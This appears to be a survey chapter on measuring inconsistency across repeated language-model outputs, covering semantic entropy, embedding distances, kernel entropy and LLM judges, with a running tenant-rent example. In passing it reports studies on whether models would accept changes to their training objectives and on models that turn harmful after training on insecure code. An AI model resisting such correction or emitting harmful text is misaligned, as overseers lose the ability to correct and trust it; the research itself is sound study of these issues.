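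With four answers, a question's entropy is 0 if all agree, 0.56 if three agree and one differs, and 1.39 if all four differ. Two answers are now grouped together if at least one follows from the other and neither contradicts the other, so an answer that only adds detail no longer counts as different.

The test covered 21 people and 150 claims, 45 of which were false. The entropy score picked out the false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. The method takes considerable computation, since each claim needs 18 new answers and a biography with seven claims needs 126. The team identifies poorly aimed questions as the main source of errors.

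This variant would help show which statements in a long reply are unstable, but it doesn't measure variation between runs as defined here. The new answers come from different prompts, which contain a specific question and part of an earlier reply. Suppose only one of ten replies warns the tenant about eviction. The model might still mention eviction every time it is asked directly about the consequences of not paying. The claim would then get a low entropy, even though most of the original replies left it out.

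The software also sets the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers to a question include a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". This rule is reasonable for finding claims the model can't support, but it doesn't suit measuring variation, because a model that declines to answer every time gets the maximum entropy even though it is perfectly consistent.

### Grouping by embedding

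Another way to group the runs is by the distance between their embeddings. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) joins each answer to its question, embeds the pair, and groups the embeddings with K-medoids. For a chosen number of groups K, this method picks K of the runs as representatives (the medoids) and assigns every other run to the nearest one, keeping the distances between runs and their medoids small.

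The software tries different numbers of groups, K, starting from two. It rejects any grouping in which some group is too spread out, and scores the rest by how compact and well separated their groups are. It stops when adding another group brings little improvement, then computes the probability-weighted entropy.

The method needs one embedding per run, whereas comparing ten runs by entailment can take up to 90 classifier calls. Each group's representative is an actual output, so a researcher can read one reply per group to see what the group represents.

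On short factual questions, it performed about as well as entailment. It had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set, mostly by small margins. With Llama-2-7B, for example, it scored 0.801 on trivia questions, compared with 0.784 for ordinary semantic entropy. On arithmetic problems, it scored 0.868, compared with 0.878. The standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.03.

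As it stands, the method would be hard to use on open-ended tasks because Raveendran's team tuned it in a way that requires an answer key. They chose the limit on how spread out a group may be, and the rule for when to stop adding groups, by testing which values best separated right answers from wrong ones. The best values also varied between models and question sets, so there is no obvious default.

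The software can also report variation where there is none, because it uses a single group only when all the embeddings are practically identical. Ten short answers such as "Paris" can meet that condition, but ten differently worded replies that all tell the tenant to keep paying will not, so the software will split them into at least two groups. It can also miss real variation, since replies that recommend opposite things can have similar embeddings.

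### Why success on factual questions doesn't carry over

The original studies tested whether semantic entropy could flag wrong answers to factual questions. Kuhn's team sampled ten answers per question from OPT models. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, which contains questions about supplied passages. On TriviaQA, the ten answers formed 3.9 groups on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

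In tests by Farquhar's team, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, against 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping. Apart from GPT-4, the models were small open ones from 2023, such as Llama 2 and Falcon. McCabe and Huang later tested semantic entropy on models with up to 32 billion parameters, including one from 2025, but they also used questions with reference answers.

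When a question has one right answer, entropy can flag errors because at most one group of runs can be right. A model that spreads its runs over four groups must be wrong in at least three of them. When several answers are acceptable, spread no longer implies error. McCabe's team built a small set of questions with several acceptable answers, including one with 722 acceptable categories of answer. A model that gave a different acceptable answer each time would have the highest possible entropy and make no mistakes. The team therefore suggests reading entropy scores as indicators of semantic diversity rather than direct measures of factual error.

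High entropy can also have different causes. Xia and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by an ambiguous request, or by there being several valid replies, from uncertainty caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. Semantic entropy doesn't separate them, as Farquhar's team acknowledges. The tenant's ten replies could have an entropy of 1.03 because the prompt leaves out where the tenant lives, because more than one course of action is sound, or because the model doesn't know the law.

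Low entropy doesn't indicate quality either. Farquhar's team limits its claims to what it calls confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and excludes errors the model makes consistently.

Success at flagging errors also doesn't show that the entropy estimate is accurate. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the answers, so a badly biased score can do well if it puts them in roughly the right order. Five corrected entropy formulas differed widely in accuracy in McCabe and Huang's simulations, but their overall AUROCs for flagging wrong answers were within about 0.0006 of one another. An estimate of the number of groups, which is not an entropy, flagged wrong answers best. Aichberger's team similarly found that they could flag errors better by leaving the probabilities inside the logarithm unnormalized, although the result is not an entropy.

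For advice or decisions, it is more relevant to check whether people applying the stated criterion would group the replies the same way. Even when the groups are perfect, entropy depends only on their sizes. Suppose all ten replies told the tenant to keep paying and complain, five by letter, three by email and two by phone. If the software grouped them by method of complaint, the entropy would be 1.03, the same as when five of the ten replies tell the tenant to stop paying some or all of the rent.

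## Measuring distance between outputs without grouping them

Grouping records only whether two replies belong to the same group, so a disagreement about how to complain can count as much as one about paying the rent. Some scores instead measure how similar each pair of replies is. These scores still work when every reply is a little different, which is normal for long advice, but they are harder to interpret.

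### Average distance and variance

Researchers usually compare two embeddings by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The distance between two replies is one minus their similarity, and the mean distance over all pairs of runs is the *average pairwise distance*. If the distance could only be 0 or 1, this mean would be the disagreement rate.

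*Embedding variance* is the mean squared distance of the runs from their average embedding. It carries almost the same information as the average pairwise distance. Let x and y be the embeddings of two independent runs, μ the average embedding over everything the model might write, and V the variance. Since x − y = (x − μ) − (y − μ),

‖x − y‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + ‖y − μ‖² − 2(x − μ)·(y − μ)

On average, each of the two squared terms on the right equals V. The last term averages zero because the runs are independent and their deviations from μ average zero. The mean squared distance between two runs is therefore 2V.

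Many encoders scale every embedding to length one. In that case, ‖x − y‖² equals 2 − 2cos(x, y), which is twice the cosine distance, so the average cosine distance is V.

The mean squared distance from the average embedding needs a small correction when the number of runs is finite, because the runs lie slightly closer to their own average than to μ. Suppose three runs have the embeddings (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The pairwise cosine distances are 0, 0.4 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.267. The mean squared distance from the average embedding is 0.178, and multiplying it by N/(N − 1), here 3/2, also gives 0.267. A study should state whether it applies this correction, although the difference is only 2% with 50 runs.

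Both scores measure how tightly the replies cluster but not how they are arranged. Suppose a model gives two different answers, twice each, with a similarity of zero between the two answers. The average distance between replies is 0.67. The average is also 0.67 if the model gives four partly overlapping answers, each with a similarity of one third to every other.

### Kernel language entropy

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, propose a score that does distinguish these cases. It works as follows:

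1. Fill the N-by-N table with similarities, putting 1 on the diagonal.
2. Divide every entry by N, so that the diagonal adds up to 1.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the table. Identical replies contribute one large eigenvalue between them, while wholly unrelated replies contribute one each.
4. Compute the entropy of the eigenvalues, H = −Σ λ ln λ.

The table must have no negative eigenvalues (a positive semidefinite kernel). The eigenvalues then add up to 1 and can replace the group shares in the ordinary entropy formula.

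Suppose three runs advise the tenant to keep paying (A), to keep paying and write to the landlord (B), and to withhold the rent (C). Let A and B have similarity s, and let C have similarity 0 to both. The eigenvalues are (1 + s)/3, (1 − s)/3 and 1/3. With s = 0.8 they are 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33, and the entropy is 0.85.

| Similarity of A and B | Entropy in nats | Effective number of replies |
|---|---|---|
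| 1 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 3.0 |

The top and bottom rows match the results of grouping A and B together or keeping them apart. Nikitin's team proves more generally that, for any grouping, there is a table of similarities whose entropy equals the semantic entropy. Between those two rows, the score changes gradually, so a borderline pair no longer causes a jump. Of the two sets of four replies above, the set with identical pairs has an entropy of 0.69, and the set with partly overlapping replies has an entropy of 1.24.

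*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced the effective number in the last column as a measure of diversity in machine learning.

Nikitin's main version uses an entailment model to compute similarities. The model compares each pair of replies in both directions. Each direction adds 1 point if the second reply follows from the first, 0.5 if the relation is neutral and 0 if they contradict each other. The pair's total becomes the weight of the link between them in a network of replies. A formula called a heat kernel then turns the network into similarities, so two replies can also count as similar because both resemble a third.

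The heat kernel's setting t controls how far similarity spreads, and it strongly affects the score. For two replies, the similarity is tanh(tw), where w is their total number of points. Two replies that are neutral in both directions have w = 1. Their entropy is 0.58 at t = 0.5 but 0.09 at t = 2, although the texts and the entailment judgments are the same. The team recommends choosing t by checking on artificial networks that the entropy doesn't fall to zero too quickly. This requires no answer key, but scores from studies that use different values of t are not comparable.

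Nikitin's team tested the score only on questions with an answer key, using 12 versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023. The score usually flagged wrong answers better than semantic entropy. With the largest Llama 2 model, for example, its AUROC on trivia questions was 0.84, against 0.77 for semantic entropy. These results, like those for semantic entropy, may not carry over to advice.

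### Five models in a military crisis

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth applied an average pairwise distance to a task with no answer key. They described a fictitious 2026 crisis in which Chinese vessels harass American warships near Taiwan, and asked the models for a paragraph of advice to the US president.

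They first tried grouping the responses by two-way entailment and computing what amounts to the disagreement rate. The rate was so high throughout that it couldn't reveal differences between models. The entailment model classified most pairs as neutral in both directions, probably because each response was several sentences long and had its own mix of details. Accepting entailment in one direction, as long as there was no contradiction, didn't help.

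They switched to BERTScore, which compares texts token by token. Each token gets an embedding that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore matches every token in one response with the most similar token in the other, averages these similarities in each direction, and combines the two averages. The researchers rescaled the result to run from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones, and defined inconsistency as one minus the rescaled score.

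To interpret the scores, they had GPT-4o mini answer a set of general questions and then edit its answers in specified ways. Average inconsistency was 0.08 when it swapped in synonyms, 0.17 when it reordered clauses or sentences, and 0.37 when it changed the meaning but kept as much of the wording as possible. They took 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

The study covered five models from 2023 and 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. One simulation consisted of 20 responses to the same prompt at a temperature of 1, and its score was the average over all 190 pairs of responses. Each model produced 400 responses across 20 simulations.

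All five models scored well above the levels for synonyms and reordering. GPT-4 was the least consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. The highest score for any set of 20 responses was 0.73.

The researchers then continued the story with an American destroyer firing on Chinese militia boats and causing heavy casualties. In one version China called for calm, and in another it moved to take control of the waters and airspace around Taiwan. Every model became more consistent in both versions. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable responses. Replacing the country names with colors made little difference for most models.

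The 0.25 threshold is probably too low for this task. The edited answers used to set it kept much of the original wording, whereas two responses written separately share less wording even when they agree. In the published examples, two Claude responses with a score of 0.25 both recommended expressing regret, proposing talks and keeping forces where they were. Two GPT-3.5 Turbo responses scored 0.39, above the average for edits that changed the meaning, but both recommended contacting the other side to de-escalate while protecting naval personnel.

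Higher scores can reflect real disagreement. In a GPT-4o pair that scored 0.65, one response recommended pulling the task force back to a safer distance, and the other recommended sending more of its ships to help a damaged destroyer. A better baseline would be pairs of separately written responses that people had judged to recommend the same thing.

Which models were most consistent also depended on the form of the answer. In a separate test, the models ranked 19 options, from a diplomatic visit to a full nuclear attack. The researchers compared two rankings by computing the share of all option pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders. GPT-4, the least consistent model in free text, was among the most consistent in this test, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least consistent. Either GPT-4's prose varied more than its preferences, or ranking a fixed list is too different from writing free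 text for the results to be compared.

### Rewording against random sampling

The wargame study also compared the effect of rewording the prompt with the effect of temperature. On the four OpenAI models, inconsistency fell as the temperature fell, but at 0.2 it was still higher than the researchers expected for texts with the same meaning. They then set the temperature to zero and collected one response to each of 20 prompts with the same meaning but different wording.

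According to the abstract, such rewording can produce more inconsistency than temperature sampling. But in the detailed results, rewording produced about as much inconsistency as sampling at a temperature of 0.2 (less for GPT-4), and significantly less than sampling at a temperature of 1.

Larger changes to the prompt had more effect. Another 20 prompts varied the crisis, the country receiving the advice, and whether the model was an adviser or an automated decision-maker. For three of the models, these changes produced about as much inconsistency as sampling at a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they produced about as much as sampling at 1.2, and significantly more than at 1. But these changes go beyond rewording. A prompt about Greece and Turkey may call for different advice from one about Taiwan, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

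### Variance and the length of reasoning

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used embedding variance on questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. Most of their paper separates consistent errors from inconsistent ones, which requires a target answer. For this part they removed the multiple-choice options from the questions and measured variance alone:

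1. They collected 30 answers to each question.
2. They discarded the reasoning and kept only the final answer.
3. They embedded each answer with text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI encoder.
4. They averaged the 30 embeddings and computed the mean squared distance of the answers from that average.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, both from 2025. Variance was generally higher on questions where a model reasoned for longer, though a few question sets were exceptions.

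This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes more variation, because some questions may both have more defensible answers and take more thought. The team measured length in output tokens, which would include the answer as well as the reasoning, so differences in answer length may explain part of the trend.

The variance also doesn't show what the models disagreed about. Thirty answers that all accept the change for different reasons could have a higher variance than thirty that use similar words but are split between accepting and refusing it.

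### What counts as a large distance

An average distance has no natural unit. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports the average distance between repeated responses to the same prompts for 38 models, from 0.134 for the most uniform to 0.273 for the most varied. The second figure is about twice the first, but that doesn't mean the most varied model's replies contain twice as many ideas, or that users would notice any difference.

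To interpret a distance, a researcher needs to know what distances to expect between replies that agree and between replies that don't. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) criticize *Artificial Hivemind* for lacking a suitable reference. *Artificial Hivemind* treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign that replies had converged, and compared that threshold with the similarity of replies to unrelated prompts, typically about 0.11. Almost any two replies to the same prompt will have a similarity above 0.11, because they share a topic and format.

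Schaeffer's team looked instead at pairs of replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. They identified the different ideas by clustering the embeddings of replies to 50 prompts. For 15 of those prompts, they also had a language model label the replies. The typical similarity between replies with different ideas was 0.72 by clustering and 0.70 by labeling. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

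Some of the original finding holds, since the same-prompt pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. But much of the apparent convergence came from the replies answering the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues had no human replies for comparison, so they couldn't determine how much similarity is normal.

Converting the score to an effective number gives it a unit. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a score of v means the sample is as diverse as v completely dissimilar items. But encoders rarely score replies to the same prompt as completely dissimilar. If ten replies express ten different ideas but every pair has a similarity of 0.7, the effective number is only 3.2.

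### Different encoders and different topics

Scores from different encoders are not comparable, and a measure that works with one encoder can fail with another. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, and how far apart the topics were, then checked whether each measure put the collections in the right order. Average pairwise distance did poorly on the number of topics and evenness with the encoder MiniLM. It did reasonably well on both with Qwen3, and well only on evenness with E5.

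The team advises against using average pairwise distance because several alternatives, including the Vendi Score, did better. One likely reason is that the average levels off as the number of topics grows. In the extreme case where topics are equally common and sentences have a similarity of 1 within a topic and 0 across topics, going from 10 topics to 50 raises the average distance only from 0.90 to 0.98, while the effective number rises from 10 to 50. This leveling off matters less for ten replies that contain two or three different recommendations between them. The benchmark also used single sentences on many topics, so its ranking of the measures may not hold for long replies to one prompt.

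The topic and type of question also affect the scores. Schaeffer's team asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 subjects, and each model's metaphors about time were more alike than those about any other subject, so a study that used only that prompt would make the models look unusually repetitive. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered each of 44 questions about one research paper eight times. The average similarity was 0.664 overall, but 0.921 for factual questions such as the paper's publication details. The tasks and texts are too different to conclude that the model's other answers differed more than a river metaphor and a thief metaphor do.

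These scores are safer for comparing conditions on the same task, such as two temperatures or two model versions, with the encoder and its settings fixed. Even then, reply lengths need checking, because a change in length alone may move the embeddings.

### When distance misses the difference that matters

Even a well-calibrated distance may miss contradictions between answers. When Hoche and colleagues tested a general-purpose encoder, contradictory answers had an average similarity of 0.91. A model that tells half its users to withhold the rent and the other half to pay it could therefore get a lower variation score than one that gives the same advice in ten different styles.

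The choice of distance also affects which model looks more variable. The study of 38 models used a second measure, based on how much smaller two texts become when a program compresses them together. The two measures differed on which model varied more in 115 of 703 pairs of models, or 16%.

Distances can also grow without any clear increase in the number of ideas. Schaeffer's team compared models' responses to a plain request for a metaphor with their responses when told to write as a poet known for startling imagery. With the poet prompt, the effective number of directions in which one model's embeddings spread rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of ideas, as labeled by a language model, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 across all the models, a change that could easily be due to chance. The labels are also uncertain, because the labeling model couldn't classify 20% of the metaphors from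 the plain request and about 40% of those from the prompts that had the strongest effect.

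## Asking a language model whether two runs agree

Researchers who use a language model as the judge can change the criterion for agreement by rewriting the prompt, without training anything. But the judge's mistakes and its own variation between calls affect the measurement.

### Three ways to use a judge

The most direct design is to show the judge two replies at a time and ask whether they are equivalent. For the tenant, this might mean asking whether both replies recommend the same action on the rent, ignoring tone, order and extra steps. Comparing every pair among ten runs takes 45 calls. The order of the two replies can affect the verdict, so it is safer to ask about each pair in both orders, which takes 90 calls. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 16 judges changed their preference between two answers when the answers were swapped. Most judges changed their preference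 more often on a harder benchmark, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs less often.

In the second design, the judge reads one reply at a time and sorts it into a category, such as "keep paying", "withhold" or "repair and deduct". This takes only ten calls, and the researcher then counts the pairs that share a category. But someone has to choose the categories, and the method hides any differences between replies in the same category. If the judge puts "move out" and "borrow money for a new boiler" under "other" because they fit no other category, the two should not count as agreeing.

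In the third design, the judge scores each reply on a rubric, such as 1 to 10 for the soundness of the advice, and the measure of variation is the spread of the scores. This design also takes ten calls, but it misses the most disagreement because opposite replies can get the same score. A judge scoring the quality of legal reasoning, for example, would probably have given similar scores to the opposite verdicts that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal expert read.

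| Design | Calls for 10 runs | Calls for 30 runs | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare pairs | 45, or 90 in both orders | 435, or 870 in both orders | Differences that the criterion excludes |
| Sort into categories | 10 | 30 | Differences within a category |
| Score on a rubric | 10 | 30 | Differences that don't affect the score |

Scores can also vary even when the replies are identical, because the judge may score the same text differently on another call. *Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for Technical Telecom Question Answering* (2025) doesn't clearly separate this variation from differences between the replies. The study asked each question 20 times and reported the standard deviation of a judge's scores. It describes these in one place as scores for the same answer and in another as repeated evaluations of the same question. It takes a narrow spread as a sign of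 a stable judge, but if the answers differed, a narrow spread could also mean they were similar in quality.

### How the criterion changes the result

Treating "withhold" and "repair and deduct" as the same answer, namely not paying the full rent, lowers the tenant's disagreement rate from 0.69 to 0.56. Merging two categories cannot raise the rate, because pairs that agreed before still agree. But it can change which of two models has the higher rate. Suppose a second model advises paying in two replies, withholding in four, and repairing and deducting in four. Its rate falls from 0.71, slightly above the first model's, to 0.36, well below it.

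| | Pay, withhold, deduct | Same recommendation | Same answer on paying full rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 5, 3, 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Second model | 2, 4, 4 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The second model is slightly more variable on the first criterion and much less variable on the second. A housing charity worried about evictions would probably use the second criterion, because it cares more about whether tenants stop paying the full rent than about how they do it.

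The criterion for agreement can be something other than meaning. For example, *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) suggests grouping legal documents by whether they use similar legal strategies.

Short criteria leave the judge to decide borderline cases. For example, one reply might tell a tenant to keep paying rent, and another to keep paying unless the landlord ignores two letters. The prompt should specify whether these count as the same recommendation, preferably with examples.

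### How judge errors change the disagreement rate

Even with a clear criterion, a judge will get some pairs wrong. Let D be the true disagreement rate, s the probability that the judge splits an equivalent pair, and m the probability that it merges a different pair. The pairs that it reports as different come from two sources. Different pairs that it recognizes make up D(1 − m) of all pairs, and equivalent pairs that it splits make up (1 − D)s. On average, then,

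observed rate = D(1 − m) + (1 − D)s = s + (1 − m − s)D

With s = 0.15, m = 0.10 and a true disagreement rate of 0.10, the observed rate is 0.09 + 0.135 = 0.225, more than twice the true rate. 60% of the reported disagreements are mistakes.

| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.225 |
| 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.825 |

The error is largest for consistent models, because nearly all their pairs are equivalent and the judge has more chances to mark an equivalent pair as different. This judge would give even a perfectly consistent model an average disagreement rate of 0.15. It also shrinks the differences between models by a quarter, so a true gap of 0.20 appears as 0.15. At a true disagreement rate of 0.60, the two kinds of error cancel out.

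A single mistake raises the disagreement rate more when the judge sorts runs into categories than when it compares them in pairs. If ten runs all agree, one wrong verdict on a pair raises the rate by 1/45, or 0.02. One run put in the wrong category disagrees with the other nine and raises the rate by 9/45, or 0.20. If the judge puts each run in the wrong category with a probability of 5%, independently, s is just under 0.10.

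*Anchor and Check* (2026) reports an audit of 200 pairs of short answers that an entailment model had merged, in which 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. This figure doesn't measure m, the share of different pairs that get merged, because it depends on how much the outputs vary as well as on how good the comparison function is. With s = 0.15 and m = 0.10, about 1% of merges would be wrong at a true rate of disagreement of 0.10, but 21% would be wrong at the tenant's 0.69.

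### Correcting the rate with a human-labeled sample

Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

D = (observed rate − s) / (1 − m − s)

For the example above, this is (0.225 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 0.10. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judges that mark answers right or wrong, and the algebra is the same for judges that mark pairs as different or equivalent.

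To estimate s and m, people label a sample of pairs under the same criterion. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates the error rates by counting the judge's errors on labeled examples. Here, s would be the share of pairs labeled equivalent that the judge split, and m would be the share of pairs labeled different that it merged.

The correction divides by 1 − m − s, which needs to be well above zero. For a judge that answers at random, m + s = 1, so the denominator is zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when the denominator is small, the estimate becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply.

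It also needs a fairly large sample. Suppose people label 100 equivalent pairs and 100 different ones, and the judge makes errors at the rates above. Even if the observed rate of 0.225 were exact, the 95% interval for the corrected rate would run from about 0.02 to 0.18. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from s, so when disagreement is rare, it makes sense to label more equivalent pairs than different ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a way to divide the labeling that shortens the interval.

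Finally, the judge must make errors at the same rates on the labeled sample as on the pairs being corrected. This can fail when a researcher reuses one labeled sample for several models. Suppose two models have a true disagreement rate of 0.10. One varies its wording a lot, and the judge splits 25% of its equivalent pairs. The other is terse, and the judge splits only 5%. With m = 0.10 for both, the observed rates are 0.315 and 0.135. Correcting both with s = 0.15 gives 0.22 for the first model and an impossible −0.02 for the second.

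The remedy is to label some pairs from every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers the PPI++ estimator, which always uses labeled outputs from the model under study. It starts with the human-labeled rate in the sample, then adds the difference between the judge's rate on all the outputs and its rate on the sample, multiplied by a weight chosen to reduce the variance.

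Both methods correct an average over many pairs but don't identify which pairs the judge got wrong, so they can't repair the groups for a single task or the entropy computed from those groups. They also treat the human labels as correct, although people applying the criterion may disagree.

### Rerunning a judge on the same material

Some errors change from one call to the next, and a researcher can find them by giving the judge the same material again. The simplest measure is the share of verdicts that stay the same, but that share can be high by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) explain in *Rating Roulette* that if two raters each use the same label 95% of the time, they will agree on about 90.5% of items even if they choose at random. Agreement of 90% would therefore be slightly worse than chance.

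Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In the example it is about −0.05. For scores, a version of alpha penalizes small differences less than large ones. Researchers usually regard 0.80 as good and about 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open judges three times each on the same material. In one task, the judges decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. In the other, they chose the better of two conversations or declared a tie.

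| Judge | Alpha with itself, summaries | Alpha with itself, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the conversations. On the summaries, a majority vote over the three passes matched human labels better than a single pass, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. The paper also concludes that switching off random sampling makes judges less accurate. The evidence is weak, because accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the typical difference between passes.

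Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used far more repetitions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, and scored each answer 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the comparisons went against the judge's majority verdict for that question. For each judge, the rate was above 20% on eight questions and zero on at least eight others. At temperature zero, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's servers, but the study also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, which may have caused some of it.

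For the scores, the study reports an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance that comes from real differences between the items. It was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both judges, 44.7% of the variance was within questions, meaning a judge gave different scores to the same answer.

That percentage depends on the answers as well as the judge. The answers were all strong, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so their quality varied little. The noise in the judge's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. If the quality of the answers had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have made up only 8% of the variance. Repeated runs of one task are often similar in quality, so noise tends to make up a larger share of the variance in their scores. Even ten identical replies, scored once each, would get scores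 with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

Yagubyan also calculated how many votes a judge needs. On average, the majority of 11 votes had a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 votes were not enough for that level of confidence.

Newer judges also vary on individual items. In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B scored the answers of three Claude models five times at a temperature of 0.7. Depending on the model, 86% to 90% of the 9,045 answers got the same score every time. No model's average score varied by more than 0.0017. Averaging over thousands of answers removes most of the noise, but someone measuring the variation across ten runs of one task has too few answers for that.

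*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests a way to find unstable verdicts without repeating every call. One of its judges, Jev, gives a probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes on a set of chemistry answers, Jev changed its verdict on about 3% of items, and its average probability for each of those items was between 0.4 and 0.6. With a judge like this, a researcher could repeat calls only for borderline cases.

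These studies asked judges about quality, not whether two replies were equivalent. Equivalence may be easier to judge when the criterion is concrete, such as whether to pay the rent, but researchers should check this for their own criterion.

Repeating the same call to a judge reveals only the errors that change between calls. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses identically on both passes. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, the maximum, but it would have been the same if the judge had repeated bad scores. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked passages in AI-generated stories. Its markings for the Hausa stories overlapped strongly from one pass to another (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match), but their overlap with human markings was only 0.08 under strict matching. The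 human markings also matched one another less closely than the judge's markings did across passes, so the difficulty of the task may explain part of the gap.

### What happens when the judge changes

A second judge can reveal errors that the first one makes every time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied models that produce harmful text after training on insecure code. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored their outputs from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best aligned. When it scored 100 outputs three times each at temperature zero, 94% of them got the same score every time, and the ICC was 0.977. GPT-4.1-mini then scored the same outputs with the same prompt. Alpha between the two judges was only 0.627, and their scores differed by 2.27 points on average.

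GPT-4.1-mini scored 81% of the outputs either 0 or 10, and Haiku scored 39% that way. A judge that tends to give extreme scores will often report a wider spread than one that uses the middle of the scale, even for the same runs. The choice of judge also affected the measured difference between groups. The outputs of models trained on insecure code and on secure code differed by 1.04 points when Haiku scored them and by 0.54 when GPT-4.1-mini did.

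*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared the variation in one judge's repeated scores with the variation between judges. GPT-4o mini scored samples of model output ten times, and three judges from different companies scored 200 outputs for each measure. The standard deviation between judges was two to four times that within one judge. Alpha between the judges ranged from 0.42 to 0.68.

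The team then read the outputs on which the judges differed most. Both judges scored whether an answer was faithful to its source, but GPT-4o mini applied this criterion more strictly. It accepted an answer only if the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B also accepted answers that the source implied.

Equivalence judges could differ in the same way. If the true disagreement rate is 0.10 and m = 0.10, the measured rate would be 0.135 with a lenient judge (s = 0.05) and 0.225 with a strict one (s = 0.15). Switching from the lenient judge to the strict one would raise the measured variation by two thirds on the same runs.

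Direct tests of changing the judge have mostly looked at how it affects model rankings. They often report Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In Han and Kim (2026), *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, five judges compared answers from nine systems in 4,000 contests that people had already voted on. Tau between a judge's ranking and the human one ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so if there were no ties, the worst judge reversed the human order of about 15 pairs, the median judge six and the best judge two.

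The effect of changing the judge depends on the benchmark. *Pinned and Still Unstable* compared the rankings that four judges produced. Tau between judges ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval but from 0.42 to 0.87 on Arena-Hard, though some cut-off answers may have affected the results. The effect can also depend on the measure. *Omni-Persona* (2026) replaced GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6-sol as the judge of 11 models, and the old and new rankings correlated at 0.91 on one measure and 0.66 on another.

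A newer or larger model is not necessarily a better judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive versions of MiniMax's models. The only robust improvement from one judge to the next was between the smallest and second-smallest Qwen3 judges.

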